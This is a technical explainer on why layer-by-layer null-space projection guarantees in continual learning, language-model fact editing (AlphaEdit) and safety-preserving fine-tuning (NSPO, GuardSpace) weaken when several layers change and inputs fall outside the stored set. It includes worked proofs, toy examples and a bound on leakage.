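# Why layer-by-layer null-space guarantees fail when several layers change and inputs shift

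## What a null-space projector protects

Null-space methods change a neural network's weights while keeping its computation the same on a chosen set of inputs. They do this by confining each weight change to directions that those inputs do not use. Researchers developed them for continual learning, in which a network learns a sequence of tasks, often without access to the earlier data. A network that learns one task and then trains on a second usually gets worse at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Similarly, overwriting a single fact in a language model can change its answers to unrelated questions. Researchers later applied null-space methods to this kind of fact editing, and to fine-tuning that should leave a model's safety behavior or general ability intact.

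Null-space updates are appealing largely because a short proof shows that they leave the old outputs exactly unchanged. The proof is correct, but it applies to one layer at a time. People who use these updates usually care about the *protected behavior*, which is the set of whole-network outputs that the update should not change.

### One linear layer

Most of the weights in a modern network sit in linear layers. A linear layer takes in a vector $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$ and passes on $y = Wx$. The entries of $x$ are activations, the numbers that the earlier parts of the network computed from the prompt or image at hand. An update adds a matrix $D$ to the weights, so the layer now computes

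$$(W + D)x = Wx + Dx.$$

The output for this $x$ stays the same exactly when $Dx = 0$, however large or small the update $D$ is.

The layer's *stored inputs* (called keys in the editing literature) are the vectors that enter it while the network reads the prompts that someone wants to protect. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix $K_0$, the requirement becomes $DK_0 = 0$, so every row of $D$ must be perpendicular to every stored input. The directions perpendicular to all the stored inputs make up their *null space*. Because the layer is linear, the protection extends to any weighted sum of stored inputs, even if no prompt ever produced it.

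### Building the projector

Training algorithms and editing formulas do not normally produce updates that satisfy $DK_0 = 0$. The usual remedy is to cut away the offending part of $D$ with a matrix $P$, the *projector*:

1. Run the protected prompts through the unmodified network and record the vector that enters the layer each time.
2. Put these vectors side by side as the columns of $K_0$.
3. Form the second-moment matrix $K_0K_0^\top$. If the layer takes inputs with $d_0$ coordinates, this matrix is $d_0 \times d_0$.
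4. Compute its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The eigenvalue of a direction is the total energy of the stored inputs along it, meaning the sum of their squared components.
5. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues fall below a chosen *threshold*. With these as the columns of $\hat U$, set $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$.
6. Apply $DP$ to the weights in place of $D$.

Multiplying a vector by $P$ leaves only its component along the kept directions. If the kept eigenvalues are all zero, a stored input $x$ has no component along those directions, so $Px = 0$ and $DPx = 0$ for any $D$.

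A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the stored inputs be $(1,1,0)$ and $(2,2,0)$. The second-moment matrix has eigenvalue 10 along $(1,1,0)$ and eigenvalue 0 along $(1,-1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, so the last two directions stay and

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & -1/2 & 0 \\ -1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An update with the single row $(3,1,2)$ would shift the output by 4 on the stored input $(1,1,0)$. Multiplying the row by $P$ gives $(1,-1,2)$, which shifts the output on that input by $1 - 1 + 0 = 0$. On the input $(1,0,0)$, which is not stored, the projected update still shifts the output by 1.

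Step 3 replaces $K_0$ with $K_0K_0^\top$, which has the same null space. If a row vector $d$ satisfies $dK_0 = 0$, then $dK_0K_0^\top = 0$. Conversely, if $dK_0K_0^\top = 0$, then multiplying on the right by $d^\top$ gives $dK_0K_0^\top d^\top = 0$. The left side is the squared length of $dK_0$, so $dK_0 = 0$. The size of $K_0K_0^\top$ doesn't depend on the number of prompts, and a program can build it prompt by prompt without keeping the individual activations.

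The matrix must be uncentered. An ordinary covariance matrix is computed after subtracting the mean input, so it can have a zero eigenvalue for a direction in which all the stored inputs share the same large component. An update along that direction would shift all their outputs together.

Real activations rarely leave a direction completely unused, so step 5 uses a threshold. The directions below the threshold form an *approximate null space*, where the stored inputs have a little energy that the method treats as zero. $DPx$ is therefore not exactly zero for stored $x$, and the remainder is called the *leak*.

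### Projecting training steps

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, use the form of the gradient to explain why ordinary training interferes with old inputs. For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ is the error vector backpropagated from the later layers. A training step on a new input $x$ therefore changes the layer's output for a stored input $x_s$ in proportion to the dot product $x^\top x_s$. If the two inputs are perpendicular, the step leaves that output unchanged.

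Their method trains on the first task without any constraint. It then passes a small random sample of that task's examples through the network (100 to 300, depending on the dataset) and collects the activations at each layer. A singular value decomposition, a close relative of the eigenvector computation above, orders the directions by how much energy the activations have along them. Saha and colleagues keep the leading directions, enough of them to account for a set share of the total energy, between 95% and 100% in their experiments. These directions become the columns of a matrix $M$, the "gradient projection memory". During the next task, each gradient $G$ at that layer turns into

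$$G - GMM^\top.$$

This is the same construction, except that $M$ holds the directions in use instead of the unused ones, so $I - MM^\top$ takes the place of $P$. It also works for convolutional layers if we treat each image patch under the filter as an input vector.

After every task, the method removes from the new activations whatever $M$ already covers, decomposes the remainder and appends the leading directions to $M$. So $M$ only grows, which leaves less room for later learning. In one run, Saha and colleagues trained a small network on ten versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The first task took up 60 of the second layer's 100 input dimensions. After the sixth task, $M$ contained all 100, which made the projector zero and froze the layer.

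Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, follow the second-moment recipe more literally. After each task, their method, Adam-NSCL, updates a running average of the second-moment matrix with the new activations, weighted by the number of examples, so storage stays fixed regardless of the number of tasks. It counts a direction as part of the approximate null space if its singular value is at most $a$ times the smallest one in that layer, with $a$ set to 10 or 30 depending on the benchmark. As a check, they computed the kept singular values' share of the total, which was below 5% in every layer they plotted.

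With Adam, the projection has to come after the optimizer computes its step. Adam rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so a gradient that lies in the null space beforehand may not lie in it afterwards. Wang and colleagues let Adam compute its candidate step first, then project that step. Saha and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent, which only multiplies the gradient by a number, so the order makes no difference for their method. Weight decay, which shrinks $W$ a little at every step, would also break the condition $DK_0 = 0$ if it came after the projection.

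Neither method applies a projector to every parameter. Both papers use networks with batch normalization, whose scaling parameters are not weight matrices of this kind. Saha and colleagues learned those parameters on the first task and reused them for all the others, and Wang and colleagues penalized changes to them. In most of the experiments, each task also had its own final classifier, which the projector did not cover.

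Forgetting was low with these arrangements. On CIFAR-100, an image-classification dataset split here into ten tasks, Saha and colleagues report 72.48% average accuracy and no measurable loss on earlier tasks. Wang and colleagues report 73.77% and an average loss of 1.6 percentage points. The two groups used different networks, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. *LibContinual* (2025), a library of continual-learning algorithms, lists as a drawback of both that constraining updates leaves less room for new tasks. Later work includes *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance with Self-Supervision* (2025), which combines Adam-NSCL with self-supervised training.

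### Projecting an edit to a language model

Language models need some more vocabulary. A transformer, the architecture behind most of them, splits text into tokens and maintains one vector per token. Each layer adds its results to that vector, and researchers call the running sum the *residual stream*. If $h^{l}$ is the vector after layer $l$, then

$$h^l = h^{l-1} + a^l + m^l, \qquad m^l = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(h^{l-1} + a^l)\big).$$

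The term $a^l$ comes from *attention*, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The term $m^l$ comes from the *MLP*, or feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Its first matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the vector, a nonlinear activation function $\sigma$ transforms the result, and the down-projection matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ returns it to the width of the residual stream. The function $\gamma$ is *normalization*, which rescales the vector to a standard size before it enters the MLP.

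Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, put the projector on $W_{\text{out}}$. They rely on a common reading of this matrix as a lookup table. A fact is a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as "The latest Olympic Game", "was held in", "Paris". The vector that enters $W_{\text{out}}$ encodes the subject and relation and serves as the key, and the vector that comes out encodes the object and is the value. To change a fact, the editor first searches by gradient descent for a value that makes the model produce the new object. With the keys of the new facts in a matrix $K_1$ and the desired values in $V_1$, AlphaEdit then looks for the $D$ that minimizes

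$$\|(W + DP)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|DP\|^2 + \|DPK_p\|^2.$$

The first term makes the new facts take hold and the second keeps the update small. The third concerns *sequential editing*, in which one edit follows another on the same model. $K_p$ contains the *history keys*, the inputs recorded for facts that earlier edits wrote. No training loop is necessary for this step, because the minimum has a closed form. Writing $R = V_1 - WK_1$ for the gap between the desired and the current values,

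$$DP = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}.$$

The proof of protection requires $P$ at the right-hand end of the formula, where it multiplies $K_0$, but here $P$ is in the middle. The identity $P(AP + I)^{-1} = (PA + I)^{-1}P$, with $A = K_pK_p^\top + K_1K_1^\top$, moves it to the right-hand end.

It helps to set this beside MEMIT, an earlier method for editing many facts at once, whose update in the same notation is

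$$RK_1^\top (K_pK_p^\top + K_1K_1^\top + K_0K_0^\top)^{-1}.$$

MEMIT protects the stored inputs with a penalty term inside the matrix inverse, so an update can still change the layer's outputs for those inputs if the new facts require a large enough change. AlphaEdit removes the stored inputs from this trade-off but still uses a penalty to protect the history keys. Fang and colleagues write that earlier edits stay unaffected, but a penalty only discourages changes to them.

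Nobody can list everything a language model knows, so $K_0$ is a sample. Following MEMIT, Fang and colleagues draw 100,000 triplets from Wikipedia and record the keys. They compute $P$ once and reuse it for every edit. Since eigenvalues are rarely zero in practice, they keep the directions with eigenvalues up to $10^{-2}$. This threshold is absolute, so its effect depends on the scale of the matrix. Wang and colleagues divide the second-moment matrix by the number of inputs, while the printed AlphaEdit formula does not. Dividing by 100,000 shrinks every eigenvalue by that factor, so far more directions could fall under the same threshold. Anyone who reuses the $10^{-2}$ threshold therefore needs to know which matrix the code decomposes.

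### What the equation covers

The abstract of *AlphaEdit* claims a proof that an edited model's output stays unchanged when someone asks about preserved knowledge. The equation in the paper is narrower:

$$(W + DP)K_0 = WK_0.$$

The null-space guarantee covers one weight matrix and the vectors that entered it on the stored prompts, along with weighted sums of those vectors. It is exact only if the kept eigenvalues are exactly zero. The guarantee doesn't cover other prompts unless their activations lie in the span of the stored ones.

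The paper's own results are consistent with that gap. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, using Counterfact, a dataset of deliberately false facts. Efficacy, the share of edits after which the model found the new answer more probable than the old one, reached 98.90%. Specificity, the share of prompts about related but unedited subjects on which the model still preferred the correct answer, fell from 89.48% to 67.88%. AlphaEdit improved on MEMIT, whose specificity was 51.56%, but a fall of more than 20 points is hard to reconcile with the idea that unrelated knowledge was safe. The fall doesn't contradict any theorem, since the test prompts need not be among the stored ones and the null space was approximate. The experiment does not separate these causes.

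The edits also changed more than one layer. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) list layers 4 to 8 for Llama 3, 3 to 8 for GPT-J and 13 to 17 for GPT-2 XL in an appendix to the preprint. Wang and colleagues prove that exact protection at every layer carries over to the whole network, but in the AlphaEdit equation alone, each layer's inputs are fixed. For layer 8 of Llama 3, those inputs are the vectors it received before the edits changed layers 4 to 7.

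## When protecting every layer protects the whole network

A guarantee that treats each layer's inputs as fixed still holds when several layers change at once, provided the protection at every layer is exact. Later layers then receive the same vectors as before the edit, so the separate guarantees combine into a guarantee for the whole network.

### Why exact protection carries through

The simplest case is a plain chain of layers. Let $x^1$ be the vector that enters the first layer for some protected prompt. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights, and a fixed function $f^l$, such as an activation function, turns the result into the next layer's input:

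$$x^{l+1} = f^l(W^l x^l).$$

Suppose someone records $x^1, x^2, \dots$ in the original network and then adds to each layer an update $D^l$ with $D^l x^l = 0$. The proof is an induction over the layers:

1. The prompt is the same, so layer 1 still receives $x^1$.
2. If layer $l$ receives its stored input $x^l$, its output is $(W^l + D^l)x^l = W^l x^l$, the same as before.
3. The function $f^l$ has not changed, so it returns the same $x^{l+1}$. Layer $l+1$ therefore receives its own stored input, and the argument returns to step 2.

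The induction ends at the network's output, which is also unchanged. Neither the depth of the network nor the size of the updates matters.

The same idea works for a transformer, even though it is not a chain, since the residual stream skips past layers and attention mixes tokens. If any of the network's operations on the prompt gave a different result after the update, there would be a first one to do so, and it would receive the same inputs as before. If its parameters are unchanged, it must give the same result. If it is an updated linear layer, it receives a stored input, on which the update has no effect, so its result is also the same. Both cases contradict the assumption that its result differs, so no operation's result changes. Attention needs no special treatment because an attention block consists of a few linear layers and a fixed rule for mixing their outputs across tokens.

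If every small update made during training maps the stored inputs to zero, so does the sum of those updates. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2022) restate the Adam-NSCL result of Wang and colleagues in terms of such updates in *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning*. Their lemma uses the inputs that each layer received from each earlier task's data at the end of that task's training. If every later training step, at every layer, lies in the null space of all those inputs, the network's output on the earlier tasks' data never changes. Running the first task's data through the network after the tenth task would reproduce the activations recorded after the first, so the stored inputs stay accurate and a method can discard the old data.

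### A two-layer example

Take two linear layers with

$$W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and one stored input, $(1,0)$. The first layer passes it on as it is, so $(1,0)$ is also the second layer's stored input, and the network's output is 1. In both layers the null space consists of the multiples of $(0,1)$. These two updates respect it:

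$$D^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new weights are $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$ and $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$. The first layer still maps the stored input to $(1,0)$, and the second layer maps that to $1 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 0 = 1$. Inserting a ReLU, the activation function that sets negative entries to zero, would not change these values.

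The network as a whole used to map an input $(a,b)$ to $a + b$ and now maps it to $a + 12b$. The stored input still gives the same output because its $b$ is exactly zero.

Protecting every layer is sufficient to protect the output, but it isn't necessary. Suppose only the first layer changes, and its output on the stored input becomes $(2,-1)$. The original second layer adds the two entries and still returns 1. A layer-by-layer method would rule out this harmless update.

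### What the proof assumes

The induction uses six premises, and each one can fail separately.

- *The null space is exact.* $D^l x^l$ has to be zero, and a small value is not enough. A layer with $d_0$ input coordinates certainly has unused directions if it has fewer than $d_0$ stored vectors. With more vectors than that, there may be none. Kong and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect such a null space, and they add that the exact constraint would leave too little room for learning the new task. Their own method only keeps the size of the change below a bound, which tightens as tasks accumulate. That is a sensible compromise, but the lemma no longer applies to it.

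- *The stored inputs include every token position of the protected prompts, at every updated layer.* If the record contains only the last position, an update may change the vector at an earlier one, and attention in a later layer can carry the difference to the last position. In a model whose attention only looks backward, recording a whole text also covers every text that consists of its first few tokens, because later tokens can't affect earlier activations.

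- *The constraint covers every parameter that changes.* A bias, the constant that many linear layers add to their output, is easy to forget. If training adds 0.1 to the second entry of the first layer's output in the example above, the second layer receives $(1, 0.1)$ and the updated network returns 1.4. One can freeze biases or treat them as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. Appending that 1 to every stored input brings them under the projector. The scaling weights in normalization layers also have to stay fixed, as do the running averages in batch normalization, which can move during training even when no gradient reaches the layer. Wang and colleagues only penalized changes to the batch-normalization parameters, so even the experiments published with the original lemma don't strictly satisfy it.

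- *The step that reaches the weights, after Adam's rescaling and any weight decay, lies in the null space.* Let the stored input be $(1,2)$ and the projected gradient $(2,-1)$, so that their dot product is zero. On its first step, Adam divides each coordinate by its own magnitude, and the step becomes proportional to $(1,-1)$. Its dot product with the stored input is $-1$.

- *The activations come from the model that receives the update.* A record from a base model doesn't qualify for the chat model that a company later trained from it, even though the layers have the same shape.

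- *The prompt in use is a stored one.* The protection of a single linear layer extends to weighted sums of its stored inputs, but the functions between layers are not linear, so this extension can end at the first of them.

Whoever runs the training can meet most of the requirements on this list by recording all positions, freezing the stray parameters, projecting last and using the right model. Exactness is harder because it trades off against learning. The lemma also requires that the prompt be a stored one, but nobody runs these methods just to protect a few hundred known prompts, whose answers could simply be saved. The practical value of a null-space method therefore depends on how well it protects prompts that the lemma does not cover.

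### Three methods for language models

Two methods that came after AlphaEdit apply the same construction to safety, in opposite directions.

In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) aim to make a model safer without making it worse at other things. Their method, NSPO, builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, a safety classifier scores them, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. NSPO removes GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the model's original output probabilities and multiplies the gradient by a projector built from 1,000 samples of commonsense, math and coding data.

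Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, start with a model that already refuses harmful requests and want it to keep doing so while someone fine-tunes it on an ordinary task. Their method, GuardSpace, uses LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it. GuardSpace places a projector behind them, so that the layer computes

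$$(W' + BAP)x, \qquad W' = W - B_0A_0P,$$

where $B_0$ and $A_0$ are the starting values. Subtracting their contribution from the frozen part ensures that the model behaves as before when training begins. The starting values come from the 128 components of the original weights that contribute least to the layer's output on harmful prompts.

| | AlphaEdit | NSPO | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected behavior | Existing knowledge, during fact edits | General ability, during safety training | Refusals, during fine-tuning |
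| Weights that change | MLP down-projections in five or six consecutive layers | Linear layers in MLP and attention blocks (the method section has no list) | Adapters on the linear layers selected for tuning |
| Time of recording | Once, before the first edit | Once, before training | Once, before fine-tuning |
| Stored inputs | One vector for each of 100,000 triplets | All tokens of 1,000 general samples | All tokens of 520 harmful prompts |
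| Place of the projector | In the formula for the finished update | On the gradient | Inside the layer, at every pass |
| Main result | Specificity on Counterfact after 2,000 edits: from 83.11% to 75.48% (GPT-J), from 78.53% to 66.39% (GPT-2 XL) | Harmful replies on HarmBench: from 7.50% to 0.18% (Llama 3 8B Instruct), with most general scores within a point | Harmful replies after tuning on math problems: 3.6%, against 56.0% with plain LoRA (Llama 2 7B Chat) |

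The claims in all three papers are based on the equation for a single weight matrix. The induction would extend those claims to the whole network only if its premises held.

None of the three is guaranteed an exact null space. NSPO, like AlphaEdit, treats small eigenvalues as zero, with a cutoff of $5 \times 10^{-4}$. GuardSpace's formula keeps only directions whose eigenvalue is exactly zero, and there may be none. Llama 2 7B's residual stream vectors have 4,096 coordinates, and 520 prompts of eight tokens each would supply more stored inputs than that (4,160). If no direction has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, an implementation of GuardSpace would need a cutoff too.

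AlphaEdit also doesn't guarantee protection at every token position. The stored matrix that Fang and colleagues describe has one column per triplet, but a sentence stating the triplet's fact has several tokens, each with its own input vector to the edited matrix. The equation protects the remaining vectors only if they lie in the span of the stored ones.

GuardSpace handles the training step most robustly. The total change to the layer is $(BA - B_0A_0)P$ for any values of $A$ and $B$, so neither Adam nor weight decay on the adapters can move it out of the null space. AlphaEdit is also safe here, because it computes the projected update directly and no optimizer changes the weights afterwards.

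NSPO is more exposed because Niu and colleagues derive the protection for plain gradient descent, in which the projected gradient is the step. If the training code passes that gradient to Adam, the usual choice for language models, Adam's rescaling can undo part of the projection. Their settings also include weight decay, but this hardly matters. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a decay of 0.01, the usual form of weight decay shrinks the weights by one part in 100 million per step, or about 0.01% over ten thousand steps.

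Niu and colleagues also prove that, to first order, a small enough step along the projected gradient does not make the safety objective worse. This is because the inner product of a gradient $G$ with its projected version is $\|G\hat U\|^2$, where the columns of $\hat U$ are the kept directions, and a squared length can't be negative. It can be zero, though. If the whole gradient lies in directions that the general samples use, the projector removes all of it and the layer learns nothing.

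### Reported results and what the lemma predicts

The lemma implies that the output for a stored prompt doesn't change at all. The main experiments in these papers don't test this. They mostly measure behavior on other prompts, which is useful evidence about generalization.

GuardSpace has the clearest evidence that the projector matters. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, and measured the share of replies to unseen malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the share was 2.4% before fine-tuning and 3.6% after fine-tuning with GuardSpace. It rose to 52.0% when they removed the projector but kept the adapters' special starting values, and only to 5.2% when they kept the projector but started the adapters from zero, so nearly all of the protection came from the projector. GuardSpace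 also held up when a fifth of the examples were harmful, with 2.4% of replies flagged as unsafe, compared with 60.0% for plain LoRA.

Protected models did not always perform well on the task. Gemma 2 9B solved 77.2% of the math problems before fine-tuning and 70.2% after fine-tuning with GuardSpace. It solved 69.8% after fine-tuning with plain LoRA, so the drop is more likely due to fine-tuning itself than to GuardSpace.

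When the projector was built from 120 harmful prompts, 24.8% of the replies were unsafe, but with more than about 220 prompts the share settled between 4% and 6%. The one-layer equation holds for every prompt in the set, whether there are 120 or 520, so the whole improvement is on prompts outside the set. This suggests that harmful requests share a limited number of directions, and that a few hundred examples are enough to find most of them, at least for test prompts of a similar kind.

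After fine-tuning on SST-2, a dataset of movie-review sentences, the model gave unsafe replies in 1.2% of cases, half the original rate. Zhang and colleagues credit the projector, which limits the effect of the adapters on harmful inputs. But the method only preserves behavior, so a projector that worked perfectly would have left the rate at 2.4%. Nearly all the scores in the paper are multiples of 0.4%, which would fit a test set of 250 prompts. If the test set was that size, the difference is three replies, which chance is enough to explain.

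NSPO preserved general ability well but not perfectly. On Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, none of seven general benchmarks fell by more than 0.04 points, and one rose by 1.2. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, five of the seven fell. The paper's text gives the largest drop as 2.67%, but its results table shows a 2.92-point drop, from 96.15% to 93.23%, on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. That is a little surprising, because the commonsense samples for the projector came from AlpacaFarm, the project that also supplied AlpacaEval's test prompts, so even performance on prompts similar to the stored data was not fully protected. The projector still clearly helps. When Niu and colleagues ran GRPO with neither the projector nor the usual penalty, the model became safe but lost much of its general ability. With the penalty, it kept its ability but gained much less safety.

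### AlphaEdit's claim about hidden states

Fang and colleagues also write that their objective keeps the distribution of hidden representations, the vectors inside the network, the same after editing. To check this, they ran 1,000 factual prompts through each of three models before and after 2,000 edits. They plotted the vectors using t-SNE, which is designed to draw high-dimensional vectors as points on a flat map with similar ones close together. After editing with AlphaEdit, the points formed nearly the same cloud as before, whereas the older editing methods moved the cloud, in some cases a long way.

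An appendix quantifies the comparison with four measures. Two give the overlap of the clouds along each axis of the map. The third is the Hausdorff distance, which is large if either cloud contains a point far from every point of the other. The fourth is the share of edited points that fall inside a confidence region of the original cloud. Adding the projector to an existing method led to the smallest shifts on all four measures.

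This supports the view that the projector limits the overall disturbance, but it is weak evidence for invariance because it compares clouds rather than individual prompts. If an edit swapped the vectors of two prompts, the cloud would look the same, although the model would have the wrong vector for both. The lemma's condition is stronger, because each stored prompt must keep its own vector. Checking this requires subtracting the old vector from the new one for each prompt in the original space. Distances on a t-SNE map can't be used instead, because t-SNE does not preserve the original distances.

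Niu and colleagues made similar maps for NSPO. On general prompts, the hidden states of Qwen2.5 moved about as far under NSPO as under ordinary GRPO with its penalty, and less than under GRPO without the penalty. The weights moved further under NSPO than under either alternative. Updates that mostly avoid the directions in use would produce roughly this pattern, but a method that met all the premises would not have moved the hidden states of its stored prompts at all.

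Broad benchmarks, like the maps, show little change after editing. Fang and colleagues report that Llama 3 kept its original scores on six general language tasks after 3,000 edits, while scores with the older methods approached zero after 2,000. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, its accuracy on unrelated questions rose slightly, from 31.89% to 32.55%. The large fall in specificity was on Counterfact, where the test questions concern close neighbors of the edited facts. Editing can therefore change many of the answers nearest to the edited facts while leaving the overall distribution of hidden states and the general scores almost unchanged.

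## How much leaks through an approximate null space

The whole-network proof holds only if the leak is exactly zero at every layer. Methods that use a threshold allow a small leak. For one layer and one update, the size of this leak depends on how much energy the stored inputs have in the kept directions and on how strongly the update acts along those directions.

### Why an exact null space rarely exists

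With 100,000 stored inputs, a direction in the exact null space must be perpendicular to 100,000 activation vectors without any error.

The MLP down-projection may have no exactly free directions, even though its input is much wider than the residual stream. In Llama 3 8B, the MLP expands the residual stream from 4,096 coordinates to 14,336. Just after the expansion, the vectors still lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions, which leaves more than 10,000 directions exactly free. But the activation function comes before the down-projection and can move the vectors out of this subspace. For example, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ lie on one line, and the direction $(1,1)$ is perpendicular to both. A ReLU turns them into $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and no direction in the plane is perpendicular to both of those.

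When there are many more stored inputs than coordinates, the second-moment matrix usually has full rank. Many of its eigenvalues are tiny, but none are zero, so the exact null space contains only the zero vector. The exact projector is then $P = 0$, which blocks every update. Changing the layer therefore requires choosing a threshold below which eigenvalues are treated as zero.

### A leak in two dimensions

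Take a layer with one output, the weights $(1, 0)$ and two stored inputs, $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$. Their mean second moment is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With a threshold of 0.02, the second direction counts as free. The update $(0, 3)$ lies entirely in that direction, so the projector leaves it unchanged. Before the update, the layer returned 1 for both inputs. Now it returns 1.3 for the first and 0.7 for the second. The average output is still 1, so comparing averages would miss the leak. A threshold of 0.005 would prevent the leak, but then neither direction would be free and the layer couldn't change.

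### A bound on the leak

Let $C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j x_j^\top$ be the mean second moment of $n$ stored inputs, with eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $c_i$, and let $\tau$ be the threshold. The squared length of a vector $v$ is the trace of $vv^\top$, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \|DPx_j\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(DPCPD^\top) = \sum_{c_i < \tau} c_i \,\|Du_i\|^2.$$

The second step holds because $P$ removes the eigenvectors above the threshold and leaves the others alone. The spectral norm $\|DP\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $DP$ can stretch any vector, so no $\|Du_i\|$ in the sum exceeds it. This gives

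$$\text{mean squared leak} \;\le\; \|DP\|_2^2 \sum_{c_i < \tau} c_i .$$

In the two-dimensional example the right side is $3^2 \times 0.01 = 0.09$. Its square root is 0.3, exactly the leak on each input.

The threshold limits each eigenvalue separately, but the bound depends on their sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has 14,300 kept directions with an average eigenvalue of $10^{-4}$, and that the projected update has a spectral norm of 0.5. A single direction with that average eigenvalue contributes a root-mean-square leak of at most 0.005. All 14,300 eigenvalues sum to 1.43, which allows a total leak of $0.5 \times \sqrt{1.43}$, or about 0.6.

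That figure is an upper bound, and most updates stay below it. An update of rank $r$ can act on at most $r$ independent directions, so the sum only needs to include the $r$ largest kept eigenvalues. One AlphaEdit batch of 100 facts has rank at most 100. If every kept eigenvalue in the example equals $10^{-4}$, the bound for one batch drops to 0.05. If a hundred of them are just below a threshold of 0.01, the bound is about 0.5, even if the average eigenvalue is still $10^{-4}$. Further batches add directions, so the total leak can grow over many edits.

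The average leak can also be small when the leak on one input is large. With 100,000 stored inputs, a direction can have an eigenvalue of $10^{-4}$ because 99,999 inputs have no component along it and one has a squared component of 10. An update that scales components along this direction by 0.5 shifts the output for that input by 1.6, but the root-mean-square leak is only 0.005. If the protected behavior includes rare but important cases, the largest leak is worth checking separately.

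### Sum or mean in AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit's threshold limits the mean squared component of the stored inputs along a free direction to $10^{-7}$ if the method's matrix is a sum over those inputs, as Fang and colleagues write it, or to $10^{-2}$ if the code uses a mean.

Later measurements point to a mean. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, computed the spectrum for Llama 3 8B Instruct and found only a few dozen directions above AlphaEdit's default threshold. If the matrix were a sum, all the remaining directions together would hold a mean squared length of at most about 0.0014 per stored input. AlphaEdit's own formula makes that hard to believe. For a single new fact with key $k$ and no earlier edits, the update changes the layer's output by

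$$DPk = \frac{s}{s + \lambda}\,R, \qquad s = \|Pk\|^2,$$

where $R$ is the gap between the desired and the current value and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty $\|DP\|^2$, which is 1 in the published method. With $s = 0.0014$, the edit would close 0.14% of the gap. Similar facts in the same batch can reinforce one another, but hardly enough to explain why Yang and colleagues measured an efficacy of 99.79% with this setting. The matrix is therefore almost certainly a mean, at least in the implementation they ran.

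A mean also makes a threshold easier to reuse with a different sample size. Recording ten times as many similar prompts leaves a mean roughly unchanged but multiplies every eigenvalue of a sum by ten, so the same threshold applied to the sum would protect more directions.

### What AlphaEdit's projector contributes

Yang and colleagues propose an editor that penalizes changes to important weights instead of using a projector. To motivate it, they tested which parts of AlphaEdit account for its results. Most of these tests used Llama 3 8B Instruct and a version of Counterfact with 975 usable edits, applied in batches of 100 to layers 4 to 8.

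They first looked at the projector itself and found that, with the default threshold, its diagonal entries are close to 1 and the others are negligible. It is therefore nearly the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The same was true of the other models they edited. This suggests that the projector does little, but it only shows that few directions are removed, not how much of the inputs' energy lies in them. If all the stored inputs share one very large component, a projector that removes only that direction out of 14,336 also looks like the identity, yet it removes most of every input.

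Yang and colleagues tested the projector more directly by switching it off while keeping $\lambda$ the same. Efficacy, specificity and generalization (the share of reworded prompts on which an edit also works) barely changed over most of the range of $\lambda$. They conclude that the default projector contributes little to preservation.

Other results in their paper suggest that the projector contributes a little more than the curves imply. As a control for their own method, they applied the same penalty to every weight, which amounts to running AlphaEdit without a projector at $\lambda = 10^{-3}$. Efficacy was 99.90% and specificity was 72.22%. With its projector and the same $\lambda$, AlphaEdit had the same efficacy but a specificity of 74.95%. If the two runs differ in nothing else, the projector added about 2.7 points of specificity without reducing efficacy. That is well above the variation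 between random seeds, which had a standard deviation of 0.3 points for AlphaEdit's specificity. A gap of this size would be easy to overlook on a plot that also shows runs in which the model collapsed.

Changing $\lambda$ had much larger effects. All three scores rose sharply as $\lambda$ increased from $10^{-5}$ to 10. At $10^{-5}$, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude during editing, and at $10^{-4}$ they had large temporary spikes. They stayed bounded at $10^{-3}$ and above. Every run used the projector, so it did not prevent the collapse.

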